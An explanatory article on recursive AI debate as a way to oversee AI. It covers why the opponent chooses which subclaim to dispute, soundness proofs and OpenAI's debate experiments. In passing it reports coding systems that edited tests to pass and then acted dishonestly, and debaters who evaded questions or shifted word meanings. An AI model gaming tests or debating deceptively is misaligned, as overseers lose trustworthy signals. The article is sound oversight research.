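# Letting the opponent choose which subclaim to dispute in recursive AI debate

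## What is a recursive debate, and what does the opponent choose?

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems whose work people cannot check unaided. Two systems argue about the answer to a question, and a human who knows less than either of them decides which one won. In recursive debate, one system supports its answer by splitting it into smaller claims, and its opponent chooses one of them to dispute. The debate continues on that claim alone, and the process repeats until the remaining dispute is small enough for the human to judge. The human's verdict on that dispute decides the whole debate.

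### Why train AI systems by debate

Developers shape much of an AI system's behaviour through rewards. Each output gets a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A program can assign the score when the task has a checkable result, such as a number or code that must pass tests. Otherwise, a person has to judge the output.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposed the method, ranked tasks by how well people can handle them. People can demonstrate some tasks themselves, such as labelling an image. They cannot perform others, such as making a robot do a backflip, but can recognise when they are done well. For a third kind of task, a person cannot tell a good answer from a bad one even after reading it, because the answer is too hard to follow or its flaw is too subtle. Human approval is a poor reward for these tasks. *Writeup* (Barnes,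 Christiano and colleagues, 2020), an account of experiments at the AI company OpenAI, compares the situation to hiring a physicist and paying according to how good the answers look to a layperson, which would likely produce lazy and incorrect physics.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to current systems, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The instructions are loose, many of the decisions have several plausible options, and nobody has written down every requirement (for instance, that the agent must not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then build the paper around the most surprising one). Even an expert would struggle to grade the result. Bad grading is also harmful. Li and colleagues point to coding systems that, in slightly misconfigured training, learned to edit the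 tests so that they always passed, and in some cases went on to behave dishonestly in settings unrelated to code.

Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. Debate addresses it by having a second AI system look for flaws in the first one's work, with a reward for winning. The human then only has to rule on an objection that the debaters have already narrowed down, instead of finding what is wrong with the research project. Developers have begun to try this on language models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) reports such training, but leaves "fuzzy" tasks with no automatic check to future work. Oversight would be most valuable on those tasks.

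### One round, step by step

Papers on debate usually call the two sides Alice and Bob, or A and B. One side, the claimant, asserts a claim and splits it into subclaims, and the other, the challenger, disputes it. The judge is a human or, in many experiments, a weaker AI model standing in for one. These models may not be good substitutes for human judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that debate made human judges more accurate, while its effect on weaker language models ranged from significant improvement to decline.

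In its plainest form, the debate runs like this:

1. The claimant states an answer to the question.
2. The claimant splits that claim into subclaims and asserts an answer to each. Together these answers must yield the original claim, by a rule that both sides accepted beforehand. If they do not, the claimant loses on the spot.
3. The challenger picks one subclaim to dispute.
4. That subclaim becomes the claim of a new round, and the claimant must defend the answer already given to it. The other subclaims drop out of the debate.
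5. Once a subclaim is small enough to judge directly, with no further splitting, the judge rules on it. If the claimant's answer is right, the claimant wins the whole debate; if it is wrong, the challenger does.

A subclaim of the kind in step 5 is called a leaf, because it ends a branch in the tree of possible splits. The rule in step 2 is called the combination rule, and it turns the answers to the subclaims into the answer to the larger claim. The simplest one is "all must be true". Li and colleagues also consider majority rules. For example, a statistical assumption might count as justified if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. Each subclaim would then be about one paper. Any combination rule must be simple enough for a human to confirm that correct answers to the subclaims would give the correct answer to the larger claim.

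The judge has little work to do because step 4 discards every subclaim except the one the opponent chose. If the claimant splits every claim into ten parts and the debate runs for six rounds, the full tree has a million leaves, and the judge looks at only one of them.

It also makes the method rather harsh. Under the 2019 rules that Barnes and colleagues describe, "The winner of the new round wins the game", so a claimant with nine excellent subclaims and one bad one loses if the debate goes to the bad one. Human debating contests instead penalize a speaker for leaving any of the opponent's arguments unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would find this difference unintuitive. A judge who has heard one moving argument and one that turned out to be misleading may still want to believe the moving one, and would need explicit instructions not to.

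The procedure does not require mathematics. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a claimant has written a large change to a software project and a challenger reviews it. The challenger objects that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The claimant defends the function by tracing it step by step. The challenger picks one step, a call to a library (code that somebody else wrote), and denies that the library behaves as the claimant needs it to. The claimant cites the documentation, and the challenger replies that the documentation describes a different version from the one in use. The judge now only has to look up a version number, which doesn't require understanding the software.

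### Counting the primes up to 20

Barnes and colleagues illustrate the procedure with prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19. The claimant, who is lying, says there are nine.

To support the claim that there are 9 primes up to 20, the claimant splits the range in half and asserts that there are 5 primes up to 10 and 4 from 11 to 20. The combination rule here is addition, and 5 plus 4 is 9, so the split passes. The second count is correct (11, 13, 17, 19), but the first is too high because the only primes up to 10 are 2, 3, 5 and 7. The challenger therefore chooses to dispute the first count and says there are 4 primes up to 10.

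The claimant must now defend the count of 5 primes up to 10, and splits it into 3 primes up to 5 and 2 between 5 and 10. The 3 is correct (2, 3 and 5 itself), so the challenger disputes the 2, objecting that there is only one prime between 5 and 10. The judge can check the numbers from 6 to 10 by hand and see that only 7 is prime. The claimant loses this dispute and therefore also loses the claim about the primes up to 20.

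Suppose the challenger had picked "4 primes from 11 to 20" in the first round. The claimant would then have had a true statement to defend. An honest split was available, 2 primes from 11 to 15 and 2 from 16 to 20, and the judge would have found either half correct. The claimant would have won, and the false total of nine would have stood. Picking "3 primes up to 5" in the second round would have ended the same way. One wrong pick is enough to save the liar. (In the original example the experimenters simply mark which disagreement to pursue, and the rules of the time did not settle who should do the marking. An honest challenger who can count takes the same path.)

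The phrase "between 5 and 10" in the second split is ambiguous. If it includes 5, the claim of two primes is true, since 5 and 7 both qualify. But then the claimant has counted 5 in both halves, and the two subclaims no longer add up to the number of primes up to 10. In the example, the challenger asks in advance what the phrase means, and the claimant answers that it covers numbers above 5 and up to 10, which makes the subclaim false. If the claimant had chosen the other reading, the challenger would have disputed the split instead. A challenger can therefore dispute either a subclaim or the step from the subclaims to the claim.

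With only twenty numbers, the judge could list the primes unaided. Irving and colleagues had already described a version that no human could check directly, in which the claimant counts the primes among all numbers of up to *n* binary digits. For *n* = 100, that is about 10<sup>30</sup> numbers. The claimant gives the total and the count for the lower half, the challenger names the half that contains the lie, and the two continue in that half. After a hundred halvings, one number remains. The judge does some addition and subtraction along the way, then tests that number for primality, which is easy.

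### Where the design came from

The 2018 paper used that game only to illustrate the theory. The method Irving and colleagues proposed was looser, with no explicit splitting. Two agents see a question and each gives an answer. They then take turns making short statements up to a limit, and the judge decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. Each agent trains to maximise its chance of winning.

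The paper's running example is the choice of a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The debaters follow a single line through an enormous tree of possible arguments, without listing all the merits of both places. The hope is that a line chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree, much as one game between strong Go players is evidence about the opening move. Debate was meant to get honest information from systems far more capable than the judge. This depends on what the paper calls its central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper says that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question.

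In their small test of debate, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. With pixels chosen at random, it named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest agent and a lying agent took turns choosing the pixels, the honest agent won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could change the lie along the way. This is a toy result, but recursive debate relies on the same kind of commitment, because the claimant fixes an answer to every subclaim before learning which one the challenger will pick.

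The OpenAI team added rules for explicitly splitting an argument into parts and selecting one to pursue when it tested debate with people in 2019. Human debaters argued over puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. One debater defended the right answer and the other a wrong one. In free-form exchanges, the dishonest debater could often avoid being caught by ignoring questions, pretending not to understand them, or steering the conversation away from the weak part of the argument. Even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably choose the right answer. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes.

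So the team structured the debate into rounds. In each round, both debaters support their positions with two to four short claims and then object to each other's claims. One contested objection becomes the subject of the next round, until the debate reaches a fixed depth or nothing contested remains. Barnes and Christiano list this format as their remedy for evasive debaters in *Debate update*, a follow-up from December 2020. Later theoretical work mostly gives the two debaters different jobs, with one splitting a claim into subclaims and the other responding to the split.

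### Completeness and soundness

Theorists want a debate protocol to be complete and sound. It is complete if a claimant with a correct answer can win by answering and splitting claims honestly, whatever the challenger does. It is sound if an honest challenger can defeat a wrong answer, whatever the claimant does. In protocols that involve chance, the honest side need only win with high probability or on average.

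The prime example illustrates completeness. An honest claimant answers 8, splits that count into 4 and 4, and splits the 4 primes up to 10 into 3 and 1. Every subclaim is true, so the challenger cannot win by disputing any of them.

Soundness depends much more on how the challenger plays. If both sides split down to blocks of five numbers, the claimant who said nine has one false leaf and three true ones. A challenger who counts will reach the false leaf every time, while one who picks at random will reach it one time in four. Over a hundred halvings, with a single error in one half each time, the random challenger would almost never reach it. The promise to the honest challenger therefore holds only if every sound split of a false claim contains a false subclaim and the challenger has some way of picking it.

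## Why must a false claim contain a false subclaim?

If a false claim is split soundly, at least one of its subclaims must be false. A split of a question is sound if its combination rule returns the right answer to the question whenever it is given the right answers to all the parts. Suppose a claimant gives a wrong answer to a question, splits the question soundly, and asserts an answer to each part as a subclaim. The rules of the debate require these subclaims to combine into the claimant's original answer. If they were all right, that answer would be right too. But it is wrong, so at least one subclaim must be wrong.

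In the prime example, no pair of correct counts for the two halves of the range can add up to the claimant's nine.

The false subclaim is itself a wrong answer to a question, so the proof applies to it as well. If the claimant splits it soundly, one of its parts is false, and the same holds for that part. Because the debate has a maximum depth, this chain of false claims, called the false path, ends at a leaf, where the judge can rule on the wrong answer directly. The path exists however the claimant splits, even if the claimant makes up each split after seeing what the challenger picked, because the proof assumes only that each split is sound.

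### The definitions

Li and colleagues call the combination rule a one-step aggregator. It is a function *M* that takes a claim *x*, a list *y* of *q* subclaims, and a list *z* of answers to them, each 0 for "no" or 1 for "yes". *M* can reject a split, in which case the debater who proposed it loses. If *M* accepts the split, it returns 0 or 1, which must be the correct answer to *x* whenever every answer in *z* is correct. *M* may reject some valid splits because they are hard to check. An honest claimant then cannot use a few good arguments, but this does not weaken the proof.

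Let *a* be the claimant's answer to *x*, and let *g* be the list of correct answers to the subclaims. The rules of the debate require *M*(*x*, *y*, *z*) = *a*. If *z* equaled *g*, *M*(*x*, *y*, *z*) would be the correct answer to *x*, so *a* would be correct. Therefore, if *a* is wrong, *z* and *g* must differ in at least one place, and each subclaim where they differ is false.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a recursive decomposition of depth *d* and width *q* as a tree in which claims split into *q* subclaims each, for *d* levels. The leaves refer to an "implicit proof", a string of at most *q*<sup>*d*</sup> bits that would settle the original claim but that nobody has to write out in full. Each leaf refers to some of those bits, and its correct answer is whatever a human would say on seeing them. At every level above, the correct answer to a claim is whatever the combination rule returns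 from the correct answers to its subclaims. The answer at the top has to agree with a full check of the original claim.

Under this definition, the combination rule can hardly be unsound in the middle of the tree, because it determines what counts as correct there. Li and colleagues start from questions that already have correct answers, which the rule has to match. Under both definitions, human judgement decides what is correct at the leaves. A "false" leaf is therefore one where the claimant's answer differs from the human's, and the proof does not protect against a judge who gets a leaf wrong.

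### Three combination rules

How many of the subclaims supporting a false claim must be false depends on the rule that connects them. Suppose a contract has 40 clauses and is lawful if and only if all 40 are. A claimant who calls the contract lawful has to assert that each clause is lawful. If the contract is unlawful, at least one of those assertions is false, and there may be only one. If the contract is lawful but the claimant says it isn't, the claimant must call at least one clause unlawful. Since every clause is lawful, the challenger can successfully dispute any clause the claimant names.

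The opposite case is a claim that needs only one of its subclaims to be true. Suppose a tenant can leave early if any one of the lease's 40 clauses permits it. A claimant who wrongly says "yes" has to point to a clause and say that it permits leaving early, which is false whichever clause they choose. A claimant who wrongly says "no" has to deny that any of the 40 clauses permits it, and perhaps only one of those denials is false.

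When a claim requires only a majority of its subclaims to be true, the claimant's margin determines how many false subclaims a false claim must contain. Say a claim holds if most of 90 published papers support it, and the claimant asserts that 60 do. A majority is at least 46. If the claim is false, no more than 45 papers support it, so at least 15 of the 60 assertions, or one in four, are false. Li and colleagues contrast this wide margin with that of a claimant who asserts support from 50 papers out of 99. That claim could be false even if only one of the 50 assertions is false.

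### Halving a computation

The proof applies to more than contracts and counts, because a very wide class of claims can be restated as claims that a machine ran correctly. Suppose a claimant falsely says that a computer program started in state X and ended in state Z. The claimant must name the state Y that the machine was in halfway through. Then, as Barnes and colleagues write, "at least one of X → Y or Y → Z must be wrong".

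A false claim must contain a false subclaim because an ordinary program has only one possible next step at each point. Suppose a machine starts with 3 and doubles it four times, giving 6, 12, 24 and 48, but the claimant says it ends at 50. The claimant must then give the halfway number. If the claimant says 12, the first half is true, but the second is false because doubling 12 twice gives 48. If the claimant says 12.5, the second half is true (12.5, 25, 50), but the first is false. Any other number, such as 13, makes both halves false, so no number makes both true.

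Irving and colleagues used this to show that a debate can check an enormous computation. Each round halves the disputed part, as in their prime-counting game, so about twenty rounds reduce a run of a million steps to a single step that the judge can check. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the same idea as their standard example of a recursive decomposition. If a machine can verify a proof in *T* steps, the claim "this verification ran correctly" splits into claims about its two halves, with "all must be true" as the rule, and after log<sub>2</sub> *T* levels the leaves are single steps. So if a question's answer, whether yes or no, has a proof that a machine can check with the help of human judgements, the question has at least one sound decomposition.

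A false claim about a random process can have only true subclaims, as Irving and colleagues pointed out. Suppose the machine tosses a thousand coins and the claimant reports a thousand heads as a typical result. Each toss could have come up heads, so a challenger who checks them one at a time finds nothing impossible. The rule joining the subclaims is unsound, because a series of possible steps need not make a typical run. Fixing all the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, turns the process into an ordinary program and restores the proof. But Irving and colleagues thought AI systems could probably not learn to play that version, especially for chaotic processes, and left a natural protocol for such simulations as an open problem.

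### When the combination rule is itself in doubt

Few arguments in ordinary language have a rule as clear as addition for combining subclaims into a conclusion. In the OpenAI experiments, dishonest debaters often broke a problem down in the wrong way and then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. A challenger who could only dispute individual claims had no false claim to dispute.

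Barnes and Christiano dealt with this by adding a question to every round, which asks which answer is better given the questions and answers in that round. The challenger can choose to dispute the answer to this question too. In effect, the step from the subclaims to the claim becomes another subclaim. If the claimant asserts P, Q and "P and Q together imply C", then C follows by logic alone. So when C is false, at least one of those three assertions is false, and nobody has to agree beforehand that the split was good.

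This doesn't fully remove the difficulty, because the claimant may defend the disputed implication with further subclaims, which need a combination rule too. Eventually the judge has to check directly whether a few statements support another. Irving and colleagues give an example from category theory, a very abstract branch of mathematics. A judge who has never heard of a "left adjoint" can still confirm that if a certain construction is a left adjoint of a "forgetful functor", and both the left adjoint and the forgetful functor are unique, then the construction is unique. But they were uneasy about this, and asked whether people are good at checking logical statements full of words they don't understand.

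Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, stated the assumption about the judge in two parts in a comment on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, a 2020 essay by Abram Demski. First, every question must have a tree of decompositions that supports the correct answer, with leaves a human can verify and steps a human can verify given the answers below. Second, the human must never approve an incorrect answer on the basis of correct subanswers. The existence of a false path depends only on the second condition. The first ensures that the honest claimant has a tree to present.

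The subclaims also have to be definite, not just likely. If a hundred independent statements are each 99% likely, the chance that all of them are true is about 37%, so showing that every subclaim is likely doesn't show that the conclusion is likely. Irving and colleagues suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that the challenger can attack a weak point only if the claimant has overstated that confidence. Words must also keep their meanings. If a subclaim is true in one sense but supports the claim only in another, the challenger has no clearly false statement to dispute.

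Demski tries to do without combination rules. He assumes that every bad argument has a "defeater", an explanation that shows a human what is wrong with it, and that a bad defeater has a defeater of its own. The case for this is that it is hard to say what it would mean for an argument to be bad in a way nobody could explain. Shah replied that the assumption still yields a tree of decompositions, provided the human trusts the debaters' answers to questions such as "what is the best defeater of this?" Either way, Demski has to assume that a bad argument contains a fault the challenger could point to, whereas a sound combination rule allows one to prove it.

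### One false leaf, and no address

The proof guarantees that at least one subclaim is false, but doesn't identify which. Barnes and Christiano constructed an argument in formal logic that has exactly one false subclaim. The claimant has to defend a false claim F, and picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as not. The claimant then argues that A is true and that A implies F. An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. So if A is true, the false subclaim is "A implies F", and if A is false, it is A itself.

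The claimant then splits both subclaims in the same manner, using two more even-odds statements, B and C. The support for A is "B implies A" and "if B implies A, then A". The support for "A implies F" has the same form, with C in the place of B. That makes four leaves, and exactly one is false:

| If the facts are | the one false leaf is |
|---|---|
| A false, B true | B implies A |
| A false, B false | if (B implies A), then A |
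| A true, C true | C implies (A implies F) |
| A true, C false | if (C implies (A implies F)), then (A implies F) |

Each leaf is equally likely to be the false one. Every further level doubles the number of leaves but still leaves only one false, so after twenty levels there is one false leaf among about a million. A challenger who doesn't know whether A, B and C are true knows that a false leaf exists but has no information about which one it is.

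Barnes and Christiano gave the challenger a way to state this limited knowledge. Each answer in a round is given on the assumption that the claimant's earlier answers are right. The challenger can therefore give A a probability of 50% and then, assuming A is true, give "A implies F" a probability of zero. The challenger has then said that the two cannot both be true, but still doesn't know which one to dispute.

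### A true claim with a bad argument

A false claim must have a false subclaim under any sound split, but a true claim can have one too. Suppose a claimant correctly says that there are eight primes up to 20, and supports this by saying that there are five up to 10 and three from 11 to 20. Both counts are wrong (each should be four), but they add up to the right total. The challenger disputes the first count, the judge rules against it, and the claimant loses the debate even though the original claim was true.

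This can happen to careful people. Barnes and Christiano published part of an argument tree for the correct answer to one of their physics puzzles, about icebergs. They noted that the honest side would probably lose if the debate went to one node, because the node's author had not thought hard enough about which Wikipedia quotations would be available. The honest debater would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around all the forces on the iceberg, including its buoyancy in air.

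A lost branch therefore refutes the argument but leaves the original claim open. It is evidence against the claim only if the claimant could have found a better argument had the claim been true. That is a fair inference when a strong claimant is arguing a question with a known, orderly proof, but a much weaker one when the claimant knows the answer from experience and pieced together an argument afterwards. The rules count the whole debate as lost in both cases. In training, a claimant can therefore be sure of the reward only by getting both the answer and the argument right, which seems a reasonable requirement but will punish some correct answers.

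Beth Barnes, one of the OpenAI researchers, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that one debater can be thought of as having the tree of claims in mind while the other moves down it looking for a flawed leaf. If the challenger ends at a sound leaf, the claimant wins that branch, but the judge has learned only that this leaf is sound. Any conclusion about the rest of the tree depends on whether the challenger would have found a flaw if there had been one.

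### From "true" to "better"

So far every claim has been true or false, but the OpenAI team moved away from that during 2020. Under the rules in the February writeup, the judge already had to decide whether a claim together with an objection was "more accurate and helpful" than the claim alone. By December, Barnes and Christiano had the two sides debate which answer was better instead of whether a claim was true. Each side answered several subquestions and could propose alternatives to the other side's answers. They made the change because calling a statement "true" is ambiguous. Their example is "the King of France is bald", which is hard to call true or false because France has no king.

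The proof does not carry over automatically, but it can be rebuilt with "unbeaten" in place of "true". An answer is unbeaten if no other answer to the same question is better. The rebuilt proof assumes that unbeaten answers to the subquestions always combine into an unbeaten answer to the main question. Then if a rival answer beats the claimant's main answer, at least one of the claimant's subanswers must also be beatable, and the challenger can propose an answer that beats it.

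However, the supposition is much more demanding than it looks. If debaters may answer only in whole hundreds of dollars, the best answer for each of ten $140 bills is $100. These answers add up to $1,000, but the best answer for the total is $1,400. Every subanswer is unbeaten and the total is still badly wrong, although addition is a sound rule for exact amounts. The challenger can dispute the total only through the extra question about the round as a whole, and to win must persuade the judge that ten small roundings in the same direction matter. The proof still holds, but it depends on that question whenever the subanswers are merely the best available.

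Comparisons also become finer towards the bottom of the tree. In the partial argument trees that Barnes and Christiano drew up for correct answers, the largest disagreement at any leaf was between roughly 100% and 96%. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they considered probably unreasonable. A layperson is supposed to be able to recognise a false leaf, but may not recognise one that is only slightly worse than its rival. Losing a branch is also weaker evidence that a statement is false, since a true statement can lose to a version of itself with a useful caveat.

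In later theoretical work, Brown-Cohen and colleagues and Li and colleagues both return to definite answers, recording each as a 0 or a 1, so the original proof holds again. Somebody still has to turn a question like "is this a good research paper?" into subclaims with yes-or-no answers.

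## Why should the opponent, and not the claimant, make the choice?

A sound split of a false claim contains at least one false subclaim, but each round of the debate follows only one subclaim. Whoever picks that subclaim decides whether a false one ever reaches the judge. Recursive debate lets the opponent pick because this exposes a lying claimant and does very little harm to an honest one.

### A bridge with cracked foundations

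Suppose a claimant says that a footbridge is safe to reopen. Both sides agree that it is safe if and only if the deck and the foundations are sound. The deck is fine, but the foundations have cracked. The claimant knows this but asserts that both are sound.

If the claimant could choose, it would pick the subclaim about the deck, which is true. It would then split that into further true subclaims about the bolts, welds and boards. The judge would end up looking at a photograph of a sound bolt, and the unsafe bridge would reopen. The challenger would instead pick the false subclaim about the foundations. The claimant would have to defend it, and the judge would see a photograph of the crack.

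Now suppose the foundations are sound after all. Both assertions are true, so the claimant can win whichever one the challenger picks. A hostile challenger will go for the one that is harder to explain, and the claimant has to be ready for that, but has nothing to hide. The winners are as follows:

| The foundations are | The claimant picks | A coin picks | An honest challenger picks |
|---|---|---|---|
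| sound | claimant | claimant | claimant |
| cracked | claimant | either, with even odds | challenger |

When the claimant picks the subclaim, the claimant wins whether the claim is true or false, so the judge learns nothing about the bridge from the verdict. The verdict is also useless as a training reward, because a system gets the same reward for lying as for telling the truth. Picking by coin flip works better in a single round, but over many rounds it almost never selects the false subclaim every time.

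People use a similar trick to share a cake. One person cuts it and the other chooses a piece, so the cutter has a reason to cut fairly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Games* describes a version studied by mathematicians, in which the chooser hands the chosen piece back to the cutter to divide again, and so on indefinitely. A claimant in a recursive debate is in much the same position as the cutter, because the claimant must commit to every subclaim before learning which one the debate will follow, so the safest policy is to assert only true ones.

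All this assumes that the challenger wants the claimant to lose. A challenger with a share in the claimant's reward would be willing to pick the deck. Demski's *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* quotes a subtler case from Vojtech Kovarik, in which a debater notices a fatal flaw that is hard to explain. Pointing it out would raise the debater's chance of winning by 5%, but would also create a 10% chance of confusing the judge. The debater will point out the flaw if a confused judge means a draw, but not if it means that both sides lose. Kovarik concluded that any departure from fully opposed rewards risks giving debaters a reason not to point out each other's flaws.

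### "There is" and "for all"

The bridge example has a general logical form. An honest claimant asserts that *there is* a split of the claim such that, *for every* subclaim in it, *there is* a further split such that, *for every* subclaim in that one, and so on, the leaf reached at the end is true.

The claimant says that a suitable split into subclaims exists, and can show this by producing one. The claimant also says that every subclaim in the split is true, which a single false subclaim would refute. Checking one true subclaim would not establish that they are all true, so the opponent, who wants to find a false one, should choose which subclaim to check.

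If the claimant both supplied the subclaims and chose which one to check, every "for every" would turn into another "there is". The claimant would then only have to show that the argument contains one true leaf, which even a false argument can do. For example, an argument that the Moon is a large round cheese would pass because the Moon is large.

When a claim needs only one true part, the claimant chooses the part. For example, a tenant who says that some clause of a lease permits leaving early gets to name the clause, because a landlord who chose instead could defeat a true claim by picking an irrelevant clause. In a recursive debate, the challenger can still dispute what the claimant chose. Once the tenant asserts that clause 7 permits leaving early, the landlord can dispute that assertion.

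### The same rule in logic

Logicians divided the choices this way long before anyone thought of training AI by debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, C. S. Peirce suggested in an 1898 lecture that the difference between "every" and "some" lies in who chooses the object. In the late 1950s, Leon Henkin used the idea to interpret infinitely long sentences of the form "for all *x* there is a *y* such that for all...". One person chooses an object at each "for all" and a second person chooses one at each "there is". The sentence is true if the second person has a winning strategy, meaning a set of rules for choosing that guarantees a win whatever the first person does.

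Jaakko Hintikka soon extended the game to "and" and "or". The sentence "A and B" means that all of its parts hold, so the "for all" player chooses between them. In the logician Gabriel Sandu's version of the rules, a player called Eloise tries to show that a sentence is true, and a player called Abelard tries to show that it is false. Abelard picks which part of "A and B" the game continues with, while Eloise picks for "A or B". The game stops when it reaches a sentence with no "and" or "or", and Eloise wins if that sentence is true.

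Eloise has a winning strategy in Hintikka's game exactly when the original sentence is true by the standard definition. Because the game always ends after finitely many moves, one player must have a winning strategy, so Abelard has one whenever the sentence is false. These results are close to the completeness and soundness that theorists want from a debate protocol. In a recursive debate, however, a human's verdict replaces the facts at the bottom, and the claimant makes up the structure of the sentence during the game. The theorem also guarantees only that a winning strategy exists, so a real Abelard still has to find the false half.

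Paul Lorenzen and Kuno Lorenz developed another family of games, in which a proponent defends a thesis against an opponent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* (2022) presents their rules, which treat "and" in the same way and define the difference between "and" and "or" by who chooses. If one player asserts "A and B", the other may demand either half, which the first player must then state. If one player asserts "A or B", the other can only ask for a defence, and the first player chooses which half to give.

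The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dialogical Logic* gives an example of a bad pick. Lorenzen's games test whether a sentence holds by logic alone, so the proponent may state a bare fact only if the opponent has already stated it. Suppose the proponent asserts "*a*, and *a* implies *a*", which does not hold by logic alone because *a* might be false. If the opponent demands the second half, they have to attack it by granting *a*, and the proponent wins by repeating *a*. If the opponent demands the first half, they win at once, because the proponent would have to state *a* and the opponent hasn't granted it. So one win by the proponent doesn't show that the thesis is valid, because the proponent must be able to win against every possible pick.

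Lorenzen called these demands "attacks", and critics have complained that some of them look more like help. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes an oral examination in which the examiner picks one half of "A and B" and asks the student to prove it. This helps a student who can prove both halves, because she has to prove only one. But if a student can prove only one half and the examiner knows which, the examiner can ask for the other. The challenger's choice likewise helps an honest claimant and threatens a lying one.

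### Pinning down the liar

In the free-form debates that Barnes and colleagues describe, OpenAI's human debaters did not yet have a rule about who chose the subject, and in practice the dishonest debater often chose it. In one debate, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the density of the ice varied through the iceberg. The dishonest debater asked what "varying" meant and added a new question about something else. Judges lost track of which questions the debaters had answered, and both sides began repeating their most compelling points in slightly different words.

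The 2019 rules replaced this with structured rounds, each of which ended by selecting one contested objection to pursue. Both sides argued and objected because the team had noticed that honest debaters did worse when they could only attack a misleading argument than when they also made their own case.

The rules did not settle who should select the objection. "In order to be conservative", the team let the malicious debater do it. The liar has much less choice here than in the case where the unsafe bridge reopens, because it can select only an objection that one debater has raised and the other has contested. An honest debater who knows the bridge objects to the claim about the foundations but not to the claim about the deck, so the liar cannot select a dispute about the deck. The liar can still select whichever false subclaim is hardest to expose, or a false objection to the honest debater's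 argument, but the honest debater is right in both cases.

The rule therefore tests whether the honest debater can win the least favourable dispute available. If so, the honest debater should also win when anyone else chooses. The test is harsh on mistakes, because if the honest debater wrongly objects to the deck, the liar can choose that dispute. The rule also works only in an experiment. The team knew who was lying because it had assigned the roles, but a developer training a model would not know which debater should choose.

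### Committing before the choice

A liar can also keep the opponent's choice from exposing the lie by changing what a subclaim means after the opponent has picked it. One debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. If the opponent disputes that displacement increases, the liar says "the iceberg" means the remaining ice, which sinks lower and displaces more. If the opponent disputes that the water spills over, the liar says "the iceberg" means the ice and the air together, and an increase in their displacement would raise the water. Either way, the liar makes the disputed step true by moving the falsehood to the other step.

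The team's remedy was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the statement. The copy has no record of which subclaim the debate followed next, so it can't fit its answer to the dispute. If it answers that "the iceberg" means only the ice, the honest debater disputes the spilling, and if it includes the air, the honest debater disputes the increase. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

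On AXRP, Barnes said these saved copies were one of the things that made the method feel much more promising. Saving a copy is easy with an AI system but impossible with a person, so for human debaters the team proposed going back to the earlier round whenever an answer was surprising, or questioning a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate.

### Paying for the choice

Under the 2019 rules, the last dispute decided the whole debate. In July 2020, Demski's post *How should AI debate be judged?* (abramdemski, 2020) asked what judges were supposed to do. Christiano replied that the team was working on rules under which the debaters would return to the original claim after settling a dispute about part of it. They could then make new arguments in light of what had happened, and a debater whose earlier claim had proved untenable would eventually be penalized.

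By December the team had also considered letting both debaters propose where to go next and choosing between the proposals at random. This method doesn't require knowing who is lying. But Barnes and Christiano found that a liar could keep asking the same question and steering the debate back into it, so the debate might never reach anything the judge could understand.

So they required a debater to give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch, which they called a recursion payment. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to do this. If neither is, the debate ends. If only one is, that debater chooses. If both are, one of them is picked at random to choose.

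Suppose each choice deducts 1 point from the challenger's score and exposing the liar's false leaf adds 20. An honest challenger who needs ten choices to reach the leaf still gains 10 points overall. A liar who keeps returning to the same question loses a point each time and gains only delay. But the deduction has to be small relative to the reward. If exposing the false leaf added only 8 points, the honest challenger would do better to leave it alone, and the error would stand.

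Payments make sense only if debaters care about their scores and not just about winning, and the team had already changed the scoring for a different reason. Suppose a statement is 98% likely to be true and a dishonest debater puts it at 99.99%. The exaggerated figure looks better 98 times out of 100, so a debater who cares only about winning will exaggerate. Barnes and Christiano instead scored probabilities by the amount of evidence they provide for one debater over the other. With a logarithmic score, the exaggerator gains about 0.02 points over an honest debater in each of the 98 cases and loses about 5.3 in each of the other two, so honesty scores higher on average.

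### What if the opponent refuses to pick?

In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Demski proposes a form of debate that relies on the premise that every bad argument has a defeater. One AI makes a proposal, and the two AIs then take turns replying to the latest statement or conceding, with no subclaims to pick from. In Demski's example, a person asks how to spend a $100 bill. One AI suggests a kitten. The other objects that the person may soon have to move to a flat that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for the office. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts, and the second concedes.

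The judge scores each statement as it is made. A decisive reply earns 1 point, the player it defeats loses 2, and a player who concedes loses nothing further. The larger penalty is meant to stop a beaten player from prolonging the debate with lies. Let *p* be the chance that the debate ends after any given turn, and suppose the opponent refutes every lie unless the debate ends first. If a defeated player lost only 1 point, a convincing lie would earn 1 − (1 − *p*) = *p* points on average, which is always a gain. With a 2-point penalty, it earns 1 − 2(1 − *p*) = 2*p* − 1, which is a loss whenever *p* is below one half.

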